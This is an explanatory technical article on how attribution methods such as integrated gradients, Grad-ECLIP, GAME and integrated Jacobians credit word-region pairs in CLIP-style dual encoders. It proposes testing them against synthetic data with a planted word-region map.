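# Validating attributions of image-text similarity scores against known word-region correspondences

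## What is being explained when a model scores an image against a caption?

A dual encoder is a machine-learning model with two neural networks, one for images and one for text, whose outputs are combined only by a dot product. This produces a similarity score, which is higher when the caption fits the image. Developers use these scores to search image collections and classify pictures. The best-known dual encoder is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) explains the scores of CLIP and of two 2025 successors with the same design, SigLIP-2 and MetaCLIP-2.

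A similarity score is a single number that does not show which words and image regions produced it. Attribution methods try to identify those words and regions. To judge whether the methods succeed, we first need to know what the model does with an image and a caption.

### From patches and tokens to a score

A dual encoder might score a picture of a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right against the caption "red square, blue circle". Each of its two networks, called towers, turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding.

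In three of the eight original CLIP models, the image tower is a vision transformer, the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts the image into equal squares called patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The tower multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. In the layers that follow, an operation called attention adds to each patch's vector a weighted blend of all the others. One extra vector, which doesn't correspond to any patch, passes through the same layers, and its final state represents the whole image.

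The text tower works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 49,000. In CLIP's text tower, attention lets a token's vector draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In a caption containing "red square", the vector for "square" can draw on "red", but not vice versa. The final state of a marker at the end of the caption represents the whole caption. Each tower then applies one more learned matrix, which gives the two embeddings the same number of coordinates.

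With a for the image and b for the caption, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, write the score as

s = g(a)·h(b) = g₁(a)h₁(b) + g₂(a)h₂(b) + … + g_d(a)h_d(b),

where g is the image tower, h is the text tower and d is the number of coordinates. Nothing passes between the towers before this sum. The image tower computes the same embedding for the scene whether the caption is "red square, blue circle" or "a dog on a beach". Every term of the score is therefore an image quantity multiplied by a text quantity, and no term comes from one side alone. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) makes the same point about attribution: the similarities arise from interactions between features of the two inputs, not from features of a single input.

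CLIP scales both embeddings to length one before it multiplies them, which turns the dot product into a cosine similarity:

cos(g(a), h(b)) = g(a)·h(b) / (‖g(a)‖ ‖h(b)‖).

Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the angle between the image and text embeddings. Like the dot product, it is a sum of image-times-text products, because each embedding can be divided by its own length before the two are multiplied.

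An invented example shows the products at work. Suppose the picture consists of just two patches, the embeddings have two coordinates, and each tower simply adds up one vector per patch or token. The left patch contributes (1, 0) and the right patch (0, 1). "Red" and "square" contribute (0.5, 0) each, "blue" and "circle" (0, 0.5) each. Both embeddings come to (1, 1), and their dot product is 2. It splits exactly into eight patch-token products:

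| | red | square | blue | circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left patch (red square) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Right patch (blue circle) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If real towers worked like this, nobody would need an attribution method, because the table could be read directly from the model. But scaling embeddings to length one means the score is no longer a simple sum of patch contributions. In the example, the full picture has a cosine similarity of 1, but removing the right patch lowers it to about 0.71 rather than 0.5, because the image embedding also gets shorter. Attention is a larger obstacle because it mixes information across positions. By the last layer, the vector at the circle's position may hold information about the square, and the coordinates multiplied in the dot product don't correspond to particular patches or words. An attribution method has to trace the products of these coordinates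 back to patches and tokens.

### What training asks of the model

CLIP learned its embeddings by contrastive training, which compares matched image-caption pairs with mismatched ones. From a batch of N images and their N captions, the model computes all N × N scores, of which N are for matched pairs and N² − N are for mismatched pairs. For each image, a softmax function converts the N scores into probabilities over the captions, and the loss penalises a low probability on the true caption. The same calculation is repeated for each caption over the images, and the training loss averages the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs.

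Before the softmax, the model divides every score by a learned number called the temperature, which started at 0.07. If there are only two captions, with cosine similarities of 0.30 for the right one and 0.20 for the wrong one, a temperature of 0.07 gives the right caption a probability of about 81 per cent. Scores of 0.80 and 0.70 would give the same probability, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Training therefore leaves the absolute value of a similarity score largely unconstrained.

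Training also doesn't specify which parts of the image the model should use as evidence. The loss includes no boxes, outlines or labels matching words to regions, and any cue that separates the true caption from the others in the batch will lower it. If red squares in the training images nearly always appeared beside blue circles, a model could do well on "red square, blue circle" by detecting the circle and ignoring the square.

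### Attribution and its baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to the prediction relative to a baseline. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of information. They justify using one by pointing to how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For image models, they suggest a black image. Moeller and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for the image and a row of padding tokens, the filler that brings short captions up to a fixed length, as the baseline for the caption.

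The choice matters for a dual encoder because part of the score can belong to no particular patch-token pair. This happens when a coordinate of the text embedding has almost the same value for every caption, so that its term in the score varies, in practice, only with the image. It also happens when a black image scores well away from zero against a given caption. A method must subtract that part of the score or spread it over the pairs.

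A first-order attribution gives one number for each patch or token. For the picture above, with a fixed caption and a blank baseline, it would give each patch 1 (before scaling to length one), which is correct but doesn't show which words each patch matched. A pairwise, or second-order, attribution fills in the whole table with one number for each patch-token pair. Positive entries raise the score and negative ones lower it. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025), Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues count 196 patches and 30 tokens for one common version of CLIP, which makes 5,880 patch-token pairs. Their own definition of an explanation also includes a constant, a number for every single patch and token, and a number for every pair of two patches or two tokens, which brings the total number of pairs to 25,425. It includes these same-side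 pairs because attention mixes patches with patches and tokens with tokens inside each tower.

### Why a photograph cannot settle the matter

People usually view an attribution as a heat map, in which colour marks the number for each image patch. Suppose the heat map for "red" highlights the blue circle. The same heat map could appear either because the attribution method is wrong and the model does connect "red" with the square, or because the method is right and the model learned to rely on the circle.

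Sundararajan and colleagues had this problem with ordinary image classifiers. One common test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution fell on the leaf under the insect, but the leaf may well have helped the classifier. Another test changes the highly ranked pixels and measures how far the score falls, but the score may fall simply because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. They could think of no empirical test that separated faults in the model from faults in the attribution method or side effects of altering the input, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead.

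CLIP does not reliably use the object that the caption names. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, show a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, that CLIP appears to recognise from the surrounding water. They also used an image-editing model to move objects from 33 classes into 20 kinds of background each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, and by more than 50 for some classes. Flaws in the edited images could explain some of that loss, but the spread between classes suggests that backgrounds do matter, and that they matter more for some classes than for others. *From What to How* (2025) reports more than 220 failure cases in CLIP models, including responses to text printed in the image and to objects that often appear alongside the correct one.

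The water ouzel example also shows how easily the argument becomes circular. Agarwal and colleagues used a heat map to infer that CLIP relied on the water. They made the map by blocking groups of similar patches and recording how far the score dropped. They sorted errors into object-driven and background-driven ones the same way, so if the heat maps are wrong, the sorting is too. The accuracy drop on new backgrounds is stronger evidence because it does not depend on a heat map, but it applies to whole classes and cannot show which patches mattered in one picture.

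Moeller and colleagues' results show this ambiguity. For each of three models, they collected about 200 image-caption pairs in which less than a fifth of the positive credit for an object's name fell inside the object's box. About half were scenes such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields, where certain objects nearly always occur together. They interpreted this as a weakness of CLIP, which has trouble distinguishing objects that always appeared together in training. That is plausible given how contrastive training works, but an attribution method that spreads credit over neighbouring objects would produce much the same results, and the boxes can't be used to rule that out.

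### Faithful or merely plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards for explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output. It can meet either standard without meeting the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that convince without being faithful, and their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with a persuasive but false account of its basis. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues describe the opposite case in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026). They imagine X-ray images in which every tumour case has a small cross at the bottom, so a classifier trained on them will learn to detect the cross. A heat map that highlights the cross is then correct, though a doctor would probably call it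 a bad one.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human ratings nor human-made labels, because both bring in beliefs about what the model ought to do. By that rule, comparing an attribution with a box around the butterfly measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The same is true of a box around the red square if the model has learned from photographs in ways nobody controlled.

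### The planted map

The proposed remedy is to control what the model could have learned by training a dual encoder on artificial images and captions. These follow a planted map, a table fixed in advance that records which token refers to which patch. For the running scene, the map links "red" and "square" to the left patch and "blue" and "circle" to the right one. These links correspond to the cells that hold 0.5 in the table above. We can then compare a pairwise attribution of the trained model with the map cell by cell.

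Testing attributions against planted features is well established for single-image classifiers. Domeniconi and colleagues placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, drawing the backgrounds for all six from the same pool so that a model could not infer the class from the background. For dual encoders, no published study seems to have trained a small contrastive model on planted word-region links and ranked attribution methods against them. The nearest precedent is Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa's *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (2026). Their images are rows of ten pixels with one or two objects, and their captions follow a template such as "X is on the left of Y", so the pixel that each object word refers to is known exactly. They used the model to study how attention learns to distinguish left from right,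 not to compare attribution methods.

A planted map is still a human-made label for the data. It tests faithfulness only if the trained model uses the planted links, and researchers disagree about what it takes to meet that condition. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, takes the strict view that answers derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only when the model itself is built by hand to match them. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) runs each synthetic experiment twice. The first run uses the true data-generating function as the model, so any error must come from the explanation method. The second uses a fitted model, which adds its own errors. Domeniconi and colleagues accept trained models. Theirs reached about 99 per cent accuracy on data with uninformative backgrounds, and they consider it reasonable to assume that the shape drove the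 decision. That seems fair for a classifier with one shape per image, though accuracy alone does not show which part of the shape mattered. The inference is weaker with captions, because a dual encoder can pick "red square, blue circle" out of a batch by the word "circle" alone if no other caption in the batch mentions a circle.

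## What can a first-order attribution say about which word matched which region?

When the caption is held fixed, a dual encoder behaves like an ordinary image classifier scoring a single class such as "dog". The text embedding h(b) is constant, so the score s = g(a)·h(b) varies only with the image. Any attribution method designed for a single input can then split the score among the image patches, or among the caption tokens if the image is held fixed instead.

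Neither of the two resulting maps links a word to a region, even when the maps seem to belong together. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph with the caption "A dog is playing with frisbee". The strongest words in the text map are "dog" and "frisbee", and the image map highlights the dog and the frisbee. A viewer can link each word to its object by knowing what dogs and frisbees look like, but the maps don't show whether CLIP made the same link.

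### Gradients with one tower held fixed

In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value. Gradient times input applies this to a neural network by replacing the coefficient with the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as one input value changes. For an image map, the method multiplies each pixel value by the gradient of s with respect to that pixel and sums the products within each patch.

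The gradient describes the score only very close to the input, which can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the change in x caused the whole rise.

Cosine similarity can be flat exactly where the match is best. Take the invented scene from the previous section, where the left patch contributes (1, 0), the right patch (0, 1), and the caption's embedding is (1, 1). If we multiply the patches by brightness factors x₁ and x₂, the cosine similarity is

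(x₁ + x₂) / (√2 · √(x₁² + x₂²)).

This reaches its maximum of 1 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where both slopes are zero, so gradient times input gives both patches zero credit for a perfect match. Real towers aren't additive, so their maps won't cancel this exactly, but the example is a reason to check whether a map attributes the raw dot product or the cosine.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced to fix the flat-slope problem, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

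IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations along the line are enough. For the flat function above with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1, the correct value. The attributions sum to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. An image map therefore divides up s(a, b) − s(a₀, b), where a₀ is the black image, and leaves out the black image's score against the caption.

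Completeness requires the score to be well-behaved along the line from the baseline to the input. In the additive scene, the cosine similarity is undefined at the black image and 1 everywhere else on the line to the full picture, so integrated gradients also gives zero to both patches. The raw dot product does not have this problem.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, uses removal instead of gradients. To compute it, researchers start from a blank input, restore the features one at a time in random order, and record how much the score changes each time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from restoring it, taken over all possible orders. With 196 patches there are far too many orders to try, so researchers have to sample them.

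These methods can disagree even on a simple function. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* works through f = x₁ + x₁x₂² with a baseline of zero. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the function equals 2, of which 1 comes from x₁ alone and 1 from the two features together. Its formulas then give these values:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
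| Shapley value | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

All three methods include the joint term in the numbers for individual features. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide it in different proportions, while gradient times input counts it three times, once for x₁ and twice for x₂, so its numbers add up to 4 instead of 2. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable features equally, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such uniqueness results fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues also call it somewhat subjective to prefer integrated gradients to the Shapley value in a case where the two split a joint effect differently. How a method handles joint terms matters a great deal for a dual encoder, because every term of its score is joint.

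### Maps built from attention

Two widely used methods for CLIP work with the attention layers inside a tower instead of the raw pixels. An attention layer blends vectors called value vectors. It usually does this in several parallel units called heads, each with its own table of weights.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, track how information spreads through these layers. Their method, often called GAME, works as follows for the image tower:

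1. For each layer, take the table A of attention weights and the gradient of the score with respect to each weight.
2. Multiply the two entry by entry, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads. This gives one table Ā per layer.
3. Start with a relevance table R equal to the identity matrix, since each position initially contains only its own information. Go through the layers in order, replacing R with R + ĀR each time.
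4. Read off the row of R that belongs to the extra vector representing the whole image. Its entries are the patch attributions.

The gradient in step 1 depends on the caption, so different captions give different maps. Because step 2 discards negative products, the map can't show that a patch lowered the score. The procedure also doesn't guarantee that the map's values add up to the score.

Chefer and colleagues also explain models in which image positions and words attend to each other. For these models, they keep another relevance table with an entry for every word-region pair. The entries start at zero, and the layers that connect the two inputs fill them in. A dual encoder has no such layers, so its table would stay at zero. Only the rule for attention within one tower is useful here, and it gives one map per tower.

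Grad-ECLIP concentrates on the last layer of the image tower. There, the vector for the whole image receives a blend o = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the value vector of patch i and λᵢ its attention weight. Zhao and colleagues approximate the score as a weighted sum of the coordinates of o, using as the weight w_c of coordinate c the gradient of the score with respect to that coordinate. The attribution of patch i is then

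Hᵢ = max(0, Σ_c w_c λᵢ v_ic).

They found that the true attention weights pick out very few patches, so they use the underlying query-key similarities instead, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The text version does the same for the end-of-caption marker and sums the maps from the last eight layers.

Grad-ECLIP's maps are harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues compute them from a forward pass with a single attention head, whereas CLIP uses several per layer. When they kept the original heads, the maps also highlighted some of the context around the object. The single-head maps therefore describe a modified computation and may omit context that the unmodified model uses. Earlier layers also mix information between patches, so a high value at one position need not come from that patch alone.

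### Why one map loses the pairing

The easiest case for any attribution method is a model whose towers simply add up one vector per patch and one per token. Write u_p for the vector of patch p, v_t for the vector of token t, and M(p, t) = u_p·v_t for their product. If blank patches and tokens contribute nothing, the score is the sum of the whole table M:

s = Σ_p Σ_t M(p, t).

Now fix the caption and multiply each patch vector by a factor x_p, which is 0 for a blank patch and 1 for the patch as it is. The score becomes

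s = Σ_p x_p r_p, where r_p = Σ_t M(p, t).

The score is linear in the factors x_p, so the methods' results no longer differ. The gradient with respect to x_p is r_p, and since x_p = 1, gradient times input is also r_p. The gradient is the same everywhere on the line from the baseline, so integrated gradients also gives r_p. Restoring patch p raises the score by r_p whichever patches are already there, so its Shapley value is r_p too. An image map therefore gives only the row sums r_p of M. By the same argument, a text map gives only the column sums, c_t = Σ_p M(p, t) for each token t.

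Different tables can have the same row and column sums. Suppose the caption is just "red, blue" and compare two invented models:

| | Model A: red | Model A: blue | Model B: red | Model B: blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left patch (red square) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right patch (blue circle) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Model A matches the colours correctly, while Model B swaps them. Both give a score of 2, and every row and column sums to 1. They have identical image maps and identical text maps. A user who sees both patches and both words highlighted would probably assume the maps came from Model A.

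Computing Shapley values over patches and tokens together, as features of a single input, doesn't show which word matched which region either. The product M(p, t) enters the score only when both p and t are present, so the credit goes to whichever is added second. In a random order, each is second half the time, so each gets half of M(p, t). Summing these halves gives r_p/2 for patch p and c_t/2 for token t. In both models, the two patches and two tokens get ½ each.

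The same thing happens when a pairwise method's results are reduced to first-order values. Baniecki and colleagues prove a conversion formula for FIxLIP, their method of fitting interaction terms to the scores of many masked image-caption pairs. A token's first-order value is its individual term plus p times the sum of its pair terms, where p here is the probability that a mask keeps any given token. With p = ½ and no individual terms, the formula again gives ½ for every patch and token in Models A and B. The pair terms can't be recovered from these first-order values.

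For realistic inputs, the row and column sums leave most of the table undetermined. The table for 196 patches and 30 tokens has 5,880 entries but only 226 sums, one of which is redundant because both sets add up to the same total, so 5,655 entries are free to vary. Simple scenes are the exception. If no entry is negative and only one patch has a positive sum, every word's credit must belong to that patch. First-order maps can therefore look adequate on pictures of a single object.

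Grad-ECLIP and GAME don't return exact row sums, but their image maps have the same limitation. In any dual encoder, the caption can influence the image map only through the single vector h(b). In the example, swapping the vectors for "red" and "blue" turns Model A into Model B and leaves the sum of the two vectors unchanged. Any image map computed from the image tower and h(b) must therefore be the same for both models. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave associating each important word with its important region to future work.

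### Changing the caption

The proof assumes one map for the whole caption, but a user can also make a separate map for each word. In an additive text tower, the embedding of "red" by itself is v_red, so an image map for that one-word caption gives each patch p the value M(p, red), which is the "red" column of the table. Repeating this for every word recovers M exactly, using only first-order maps. In the example above, Model A's map for "red" highlights the left patch and Model B's highlights the right one.

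A first-order method can also produce a pairwise attribution when it is applied to two captions. With additive towers, subtracting the map for the caption without "red" from the map for the full caption again gives M(p, red) at patch p, because every other word's contribution cancels. If the maps come from deleting patches, this difference is the pair-deletion score, which is the part of the change from deleting a patch and a token together that their separate deletions do not explain.

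Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Grad-ECLIP bears on how close CLIP's text tower is to additive. Using 60 photographs, half with adjective-noun phrases and half with verb-noun phrases, they compared the maps for two-word phrases with combinations of the maps for the single words. Some phrases fitted the picture ("young horse") and others did not ("white horse", in a picture with no white horse). Adding the two word maps gave average cosine similarities with the phrase map of 0.95 to 0.98, compared with 0.54 to 0.79 for multiplying them.

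This is relevant to the text tower because Grad-ECLIP's formula is linear in the text embedding before it sets negative values to zero. If the embedding of a phrase were a weighted sum of its words' embeddings, the maps would combine in the same way. But the similarity of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it appears, because taking the larger of the two word maps at each point did almost as well as adding them, with similarities of 0.93 to 0.97. The mismatched phrases are also an easy test. In the "white horse" example, the map for "white" highlights nothing, so the sum is the map for "horse".

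The scores are less clearly additive. For phrases that fitted the photograph, the added word's score alone explained 61 per cent of the variation in the phrase's score, with both measured relative to the base word's score. For mismatched phrases, it explained only 11 per cent. Additivity may be a reasonable first approximation for short, sensible phrases, but that isn't enough to trust every column recovered this way.

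Some failures come from the arithmetic of the maps rather than from language. Scaling the text embedding to length one makes the subtraction inaccurate even when the tower is additive. In the scene with the caption "red square, blue circle", the text embedding is (1, 1), which scales to about (0.71, 0.71). Without "red" it is (0.5, 1), which scales to about (0.45, 0.89). If the image is left unscaled, the difference between the two maps is about +0.26 on the left patch and −0.19 on the right, a false negative link between "red" and the blue circle. Multiplying each map by the length of its unscaled text embedding before subtracting gives the correct values of 0.5 and 0.

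Removing negative values also makes negative contributions impossible to recover from any set of one-word maps. If "red" contributes −1 at some patch and "blue" contributes +1, a Grad-ECLIP map for "red" shows 0 there. GAME departs further from additivity because it multiplies tables from successive layers, each of which already contains the gradient. Even with an additive text tower, GAME's maps for single words need not add up to its map for the caption.

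### When words change each other's meaning

The more serious difficulty is that a word in a caption may not do what it does in isolation. Imagine a picture with a sausage in a bun in one patch and a dog in the other, and a model that understands the phrase "hot dog". Its image maps might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Caption | Sausage patch | Dog patch |
|---|---|---|
| "hot" | 0 | 0 |
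| "dog" | 0 | 1 |
| "hot dog" | 1 | 0 |

A one-word query links "dog" to the animal. Subtracting the map for "hot" from the map for "hot dog" links "dog" to the sausage. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures what "dog" matches alone, and the second measures what it adds once "hot" is there. Neither method produces word maps that add up to the map of the full caption. The "hot dog" map is 1 on the sausage and 0 on the animal, but the one-word maps add up to 0 and 1, and the two subtraction maps add up to 2 and −1.

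Real captions raise the same problem in less obvious ways. In CLIP's text encoder, the representation of "square" can depend on an earlier "red", so deleting "red" also changes that representation, and subtraction attributes the whole change to "red". The same can happen with pieces of words. *Metagame* shows a photograph of two dogs in which the piece "york" is linked to both dogs, while the full breed name "yorkshire" is linked only to the Yorkshire dog. Some words also don't refer to a region on their own. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a location word, as in "left sphere", had no effect on how well the map matched the object. A blank column for "left" might therefore mean that CLIP ignored the word, or that the word has some effect other than highlighting a region.

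*Metagame* turns caption variation into a general procedure. It makes an image map, for example with Grad-ECLIP, for every subset of the caption's tokens, and then calculates each token's Shapley value at each patch. In the hot dog example (taking the map of an empty caption to be zero), "dog" gets the average of its one-word and subtraction maps, which is 0.5 on both patches. "Hot" gets 0.5 on the sausage and −0.5 on the dog. The two words' values now add up to the full caption's map at each patch, but half of the credit for "dog" still falls on an animal that map doesn't highlight. The totals are right because the Shapley value follows a fair rule for splitting joint effects, but that rule can't identify which word matched the sausage, because the phrase as a whole matched it. For cases like this, the same procedure can also measure the joint effect of two tokens on a patch.

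Using every subset takes 2ⁿ maps for n tokens, or 16 for four tokens and 1,024 for ten. *Metagame* recommends exact calculation below 20 tokens and sampling above that. On grids of four labelled pictures, it improves Grad-ECLIP and GAME from chance level to placing most of their credit on the right word-picture pairs. This test is a favourable case because its words are object names, such as "fish", "koala", "balloon" and "laptop", which are unlikely to change each other's meaning.

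A single first-order map of a whole caption therefore cannot recover pairings. Moeller and colleagues give this limit as a reason for developing integrated Jacobians, a gradient-based pairwise method, but it does not apply to a set of maps made with varied captions. Such a set recovers the table exactly if the text tower is additive and the maps keep their signs and scale. Otherwise the result also depends on how the user chooses to divide up the words' combined effect.

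## How do gradient methods credit pairs of words and regions?

A single image map for a whole caption contains at best the row sums of the patch-token table, whereas integrated Jacobians give a value for each cell. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, developed the method for models that compare two texts using one shared encoder. Moeller and colleagues later extended it to CLIP, which uses different networks for images and text. Their version works for any differentiable dual encoder without retraining.

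### From four scores to a table

Write a₀ for the black image and b₀ for the row of padding tokens. The derivation starts from four scores:

D = s(a, b) − s(a₀, b) − s(a, b₀) + s(a₀, b₀).

Replacing the black image with the picture changes the score by s(a, b) − s(a₀, b) when the caption is present, and by s(a, b₀) − s(a₀, b₀) when padding replaces the caption. D is the difference between these two changes, so anything the picture adds regardless of the text, or the text adds regardless of the picture, cancels out. D is also the pair-deletion score for deleting the whole image and the whole caption.

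The next steps divide D among pairs of input values:

1. The difference between two values of a function is the integral of its slope between them. Using this fact once for the caption and once for the image turns D into a double integral of the mixed derivative ∂²s/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ, added up over all image values xᵢ and text values yⱼ. The mixed derivative measures how much the effect of changing xᵢ depends on yⱼ.
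2. In a dual encoder, s(x, y) = Σ_k g_k(x)h_k(y), so the mixed derivative is Σ_k (∂g_k/∂xᵢ)(∂h_k/∂yⱼ). The image slopes don't depend on the caption and the text slopes don't depend on the image. For each k, the double integral therefore separates into an image integral times a text integral.
3. Take each integral along a straight line from the baseline to the input, as integrated gradients does. For the image tower, this gives the average slopes Jᵃ_ki = ∫₀¹ ∂g_k(a₀ + α(a − a₀))/∂xᵢ dα. The text tower gives Jᵇ_kj in the same way. A table of the slopes of every output with respect to every input is a Jacobian, hence the method's name.
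4. Multiply the average slopes by the distances from the baselines and sum over the embedding coordinates:

A_ij = (a − a₀)ᵢ (Σ_k Jᵃ_ki Jᵇ_kj) (b − b₀)ⱼ.

The entries of A add up to D, apart from numerical error in the integrals. With 50 points on each line, step 2 reduces the number of evaluations to 100, from the 2,500 needed to cover every combination. Step 2 would fail for a model whose words and patches attend to each other.

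Each patch or token is a vector of many numbers, so A has many entries for each patch-token pair. If each vector held 512 numbers, 196 patches and 30 tokens would give about 1.5 billion entries. Moeller and colleagues sum the entries for each pair, which leaves 5,880 values.

There is a simpler way to write the result. For patch p, let u_p be the vector whose k-th coordinate is the integrated-gradients attribution of g_k to that patch, and define v_t for token t in the same way. Then

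A(p, t) = u_p·v_t.

The vectors u_p add up to g(a) − g(a₀), and the vectors v_t add up to h(b) − h(b₀). Integrated Jacobians thus treat each tower as additive. They divide each embedding's change from its baseline among the positions, then multiply the shares from the two towers. If the towers really are additive, the result is the table M(p, t) from the previous section. Otherwise, its accuracy depends on how well integrated gradients divides each embedding's change among the positions.

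### What the row sums contain

Adding up a row of the table gives

Σ_t A(p, t) = u_p·h(b) − u_p·h(b₀).

The term u_p·h(b) is the ordinary integrated-gradients value of patch p for the caption. With the caption fixed, the score is a weighted sum of the image coordinates g_k, and integrated gradients applies the same weights to their attributions. Likewise, u_p·h(b₀) is the patch's value for the padding text. Summing the table over tokens therefore gives the integrated-gradients map for the caption minus the map for the padding text. Researchers can check their code by computing the two maps separately and comparing their difference with the row sums.

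The subtraction can also change which patches stand out. A patch that raises the score for any text, including padding, will be bright in an ordinary integrated-gradients map, but its row sum may be close to zero because its effect isn't specific to this caption.

The previous section described another way to get a column for "red", by subtracting the map for the caption without "red" from the map for the full caption. With integrated gradients as the first-order method, this gives u_p·(h(b) − h(b without "red")), whereas integrated Jacobians give u_p·v_red. Both use the same image term, u_p, and differ only in how they compute the contribution of "red" to the text embedding.

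This means that integrated Jacobians don't resolve the "hot dog" problem. Take a text tower that embeds "dog" in an animal direction and moves towards a sausage direction as "hot" is added:

h = y_dog · [(1 − y_hot) · animal + y_hot · sausage],

where y_hot and y_dog rise from 0 to 1 along the line from the baseline. If the sausage patch matches only the sausage direction and the dog patch only the animal direction, integrated Jacobians give the same values as *Metagame*'s Shapley calculation, with half of the credit for "dog" still on the animal.

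### When the baseline does not score zero

Moeller and colleagues want the table to add up to the score itself, so they assume that the three scores involving a baseline are close to zero. Suppose instead that, in the invented scene, the black image has the embedding (0.2, 0.2) and the padding text (0.1, 0.1), and the patches and tokens add their usual vectors to these. The score is now 2.64, and the baseline scores are 0.44, 0.24 and 0.04. D is still 2, and each of the eight cells keeps its correct value of 0.5 or 0. The remaining 0.64 doesn't belong to any pair, so the table no longer adds up to the whole score, but it still shows which word matched which patch.

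In their 2023 paper, Möller and colleagues forced the baseline scores to zero by subtracting the baseline's embedding from every embedding. They also replaced cosine similarity with the raw dot product, because a zero vector can't be scaled to length one. Both changes alter the scores, so they had to fine-tune the models. Their best adjusted model scored 85.9 on a standard test of sentence similarity, compared with 87.6 for its unadjusted counterpart. For a given set of weights, the subtraction changes the score to fit the attribution table but leaves the table itself unchanged, because subtracting a constant vector doesn't change any slopes.

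A follow-up by Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024), *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, tested what happens without the shift. About 86 per cent of the similarities between a sentence and its padding baseline were within 0.1 of zero. But the two padding baselines were nearly identical, with a similarity close to 1, so the table added up to roughly the score plus one. Even for two unrelated sentences, the credit divided among their words would total about one. CLIP may not have this problem, because its black image and padding text pass through different towers, but its training doesn't guarantee that their similarity is zero. Calculating the three baseline scores for each image-caption pair would settle this and take little compute.

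To see how much the baselines mattered, Möller and colleagues compared tables from a shifted and an unshifted model that they had fine-tuned in the same way. For sentence pairs scoring above 0.75, the rank correlation between the tables averaged 0.81 at layer eleven. For pairs scoring above 0.5, it was 0.60 at layer ten and 0.40 at layer nine. The largest entries agreed better, but the tables did not agree for very dissimilar sentences. Some of the disagreement may arise because fine-tuning left the two models with different weights.

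*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* cites this comparison as evidence that baseline scores can be ignored in practice when explaining CLIP. But the results support this only for similar sentences and layers near the output, and they don't cover images.

The baseline can affect individual cells as well as the total. The formula multiplies by (a − a₀)ᵢ, so at the pixel level a black object gets exactly zero against a black baseline, however much the model relies on it. Images made for a planted-map test should therefore avoid black shapes, or the test should use another baseline. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) averages over several baselines from the training data when no single one is clearly right. If this were done for integrated Jacobians, with image and text baselines drawn independently, the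 average table would add up to (g(a) − ḡ)·(h(b) − h̄), where ḡ and h̄ are the average baseline embeddings. This would remove whatever all images or all captions have in common.

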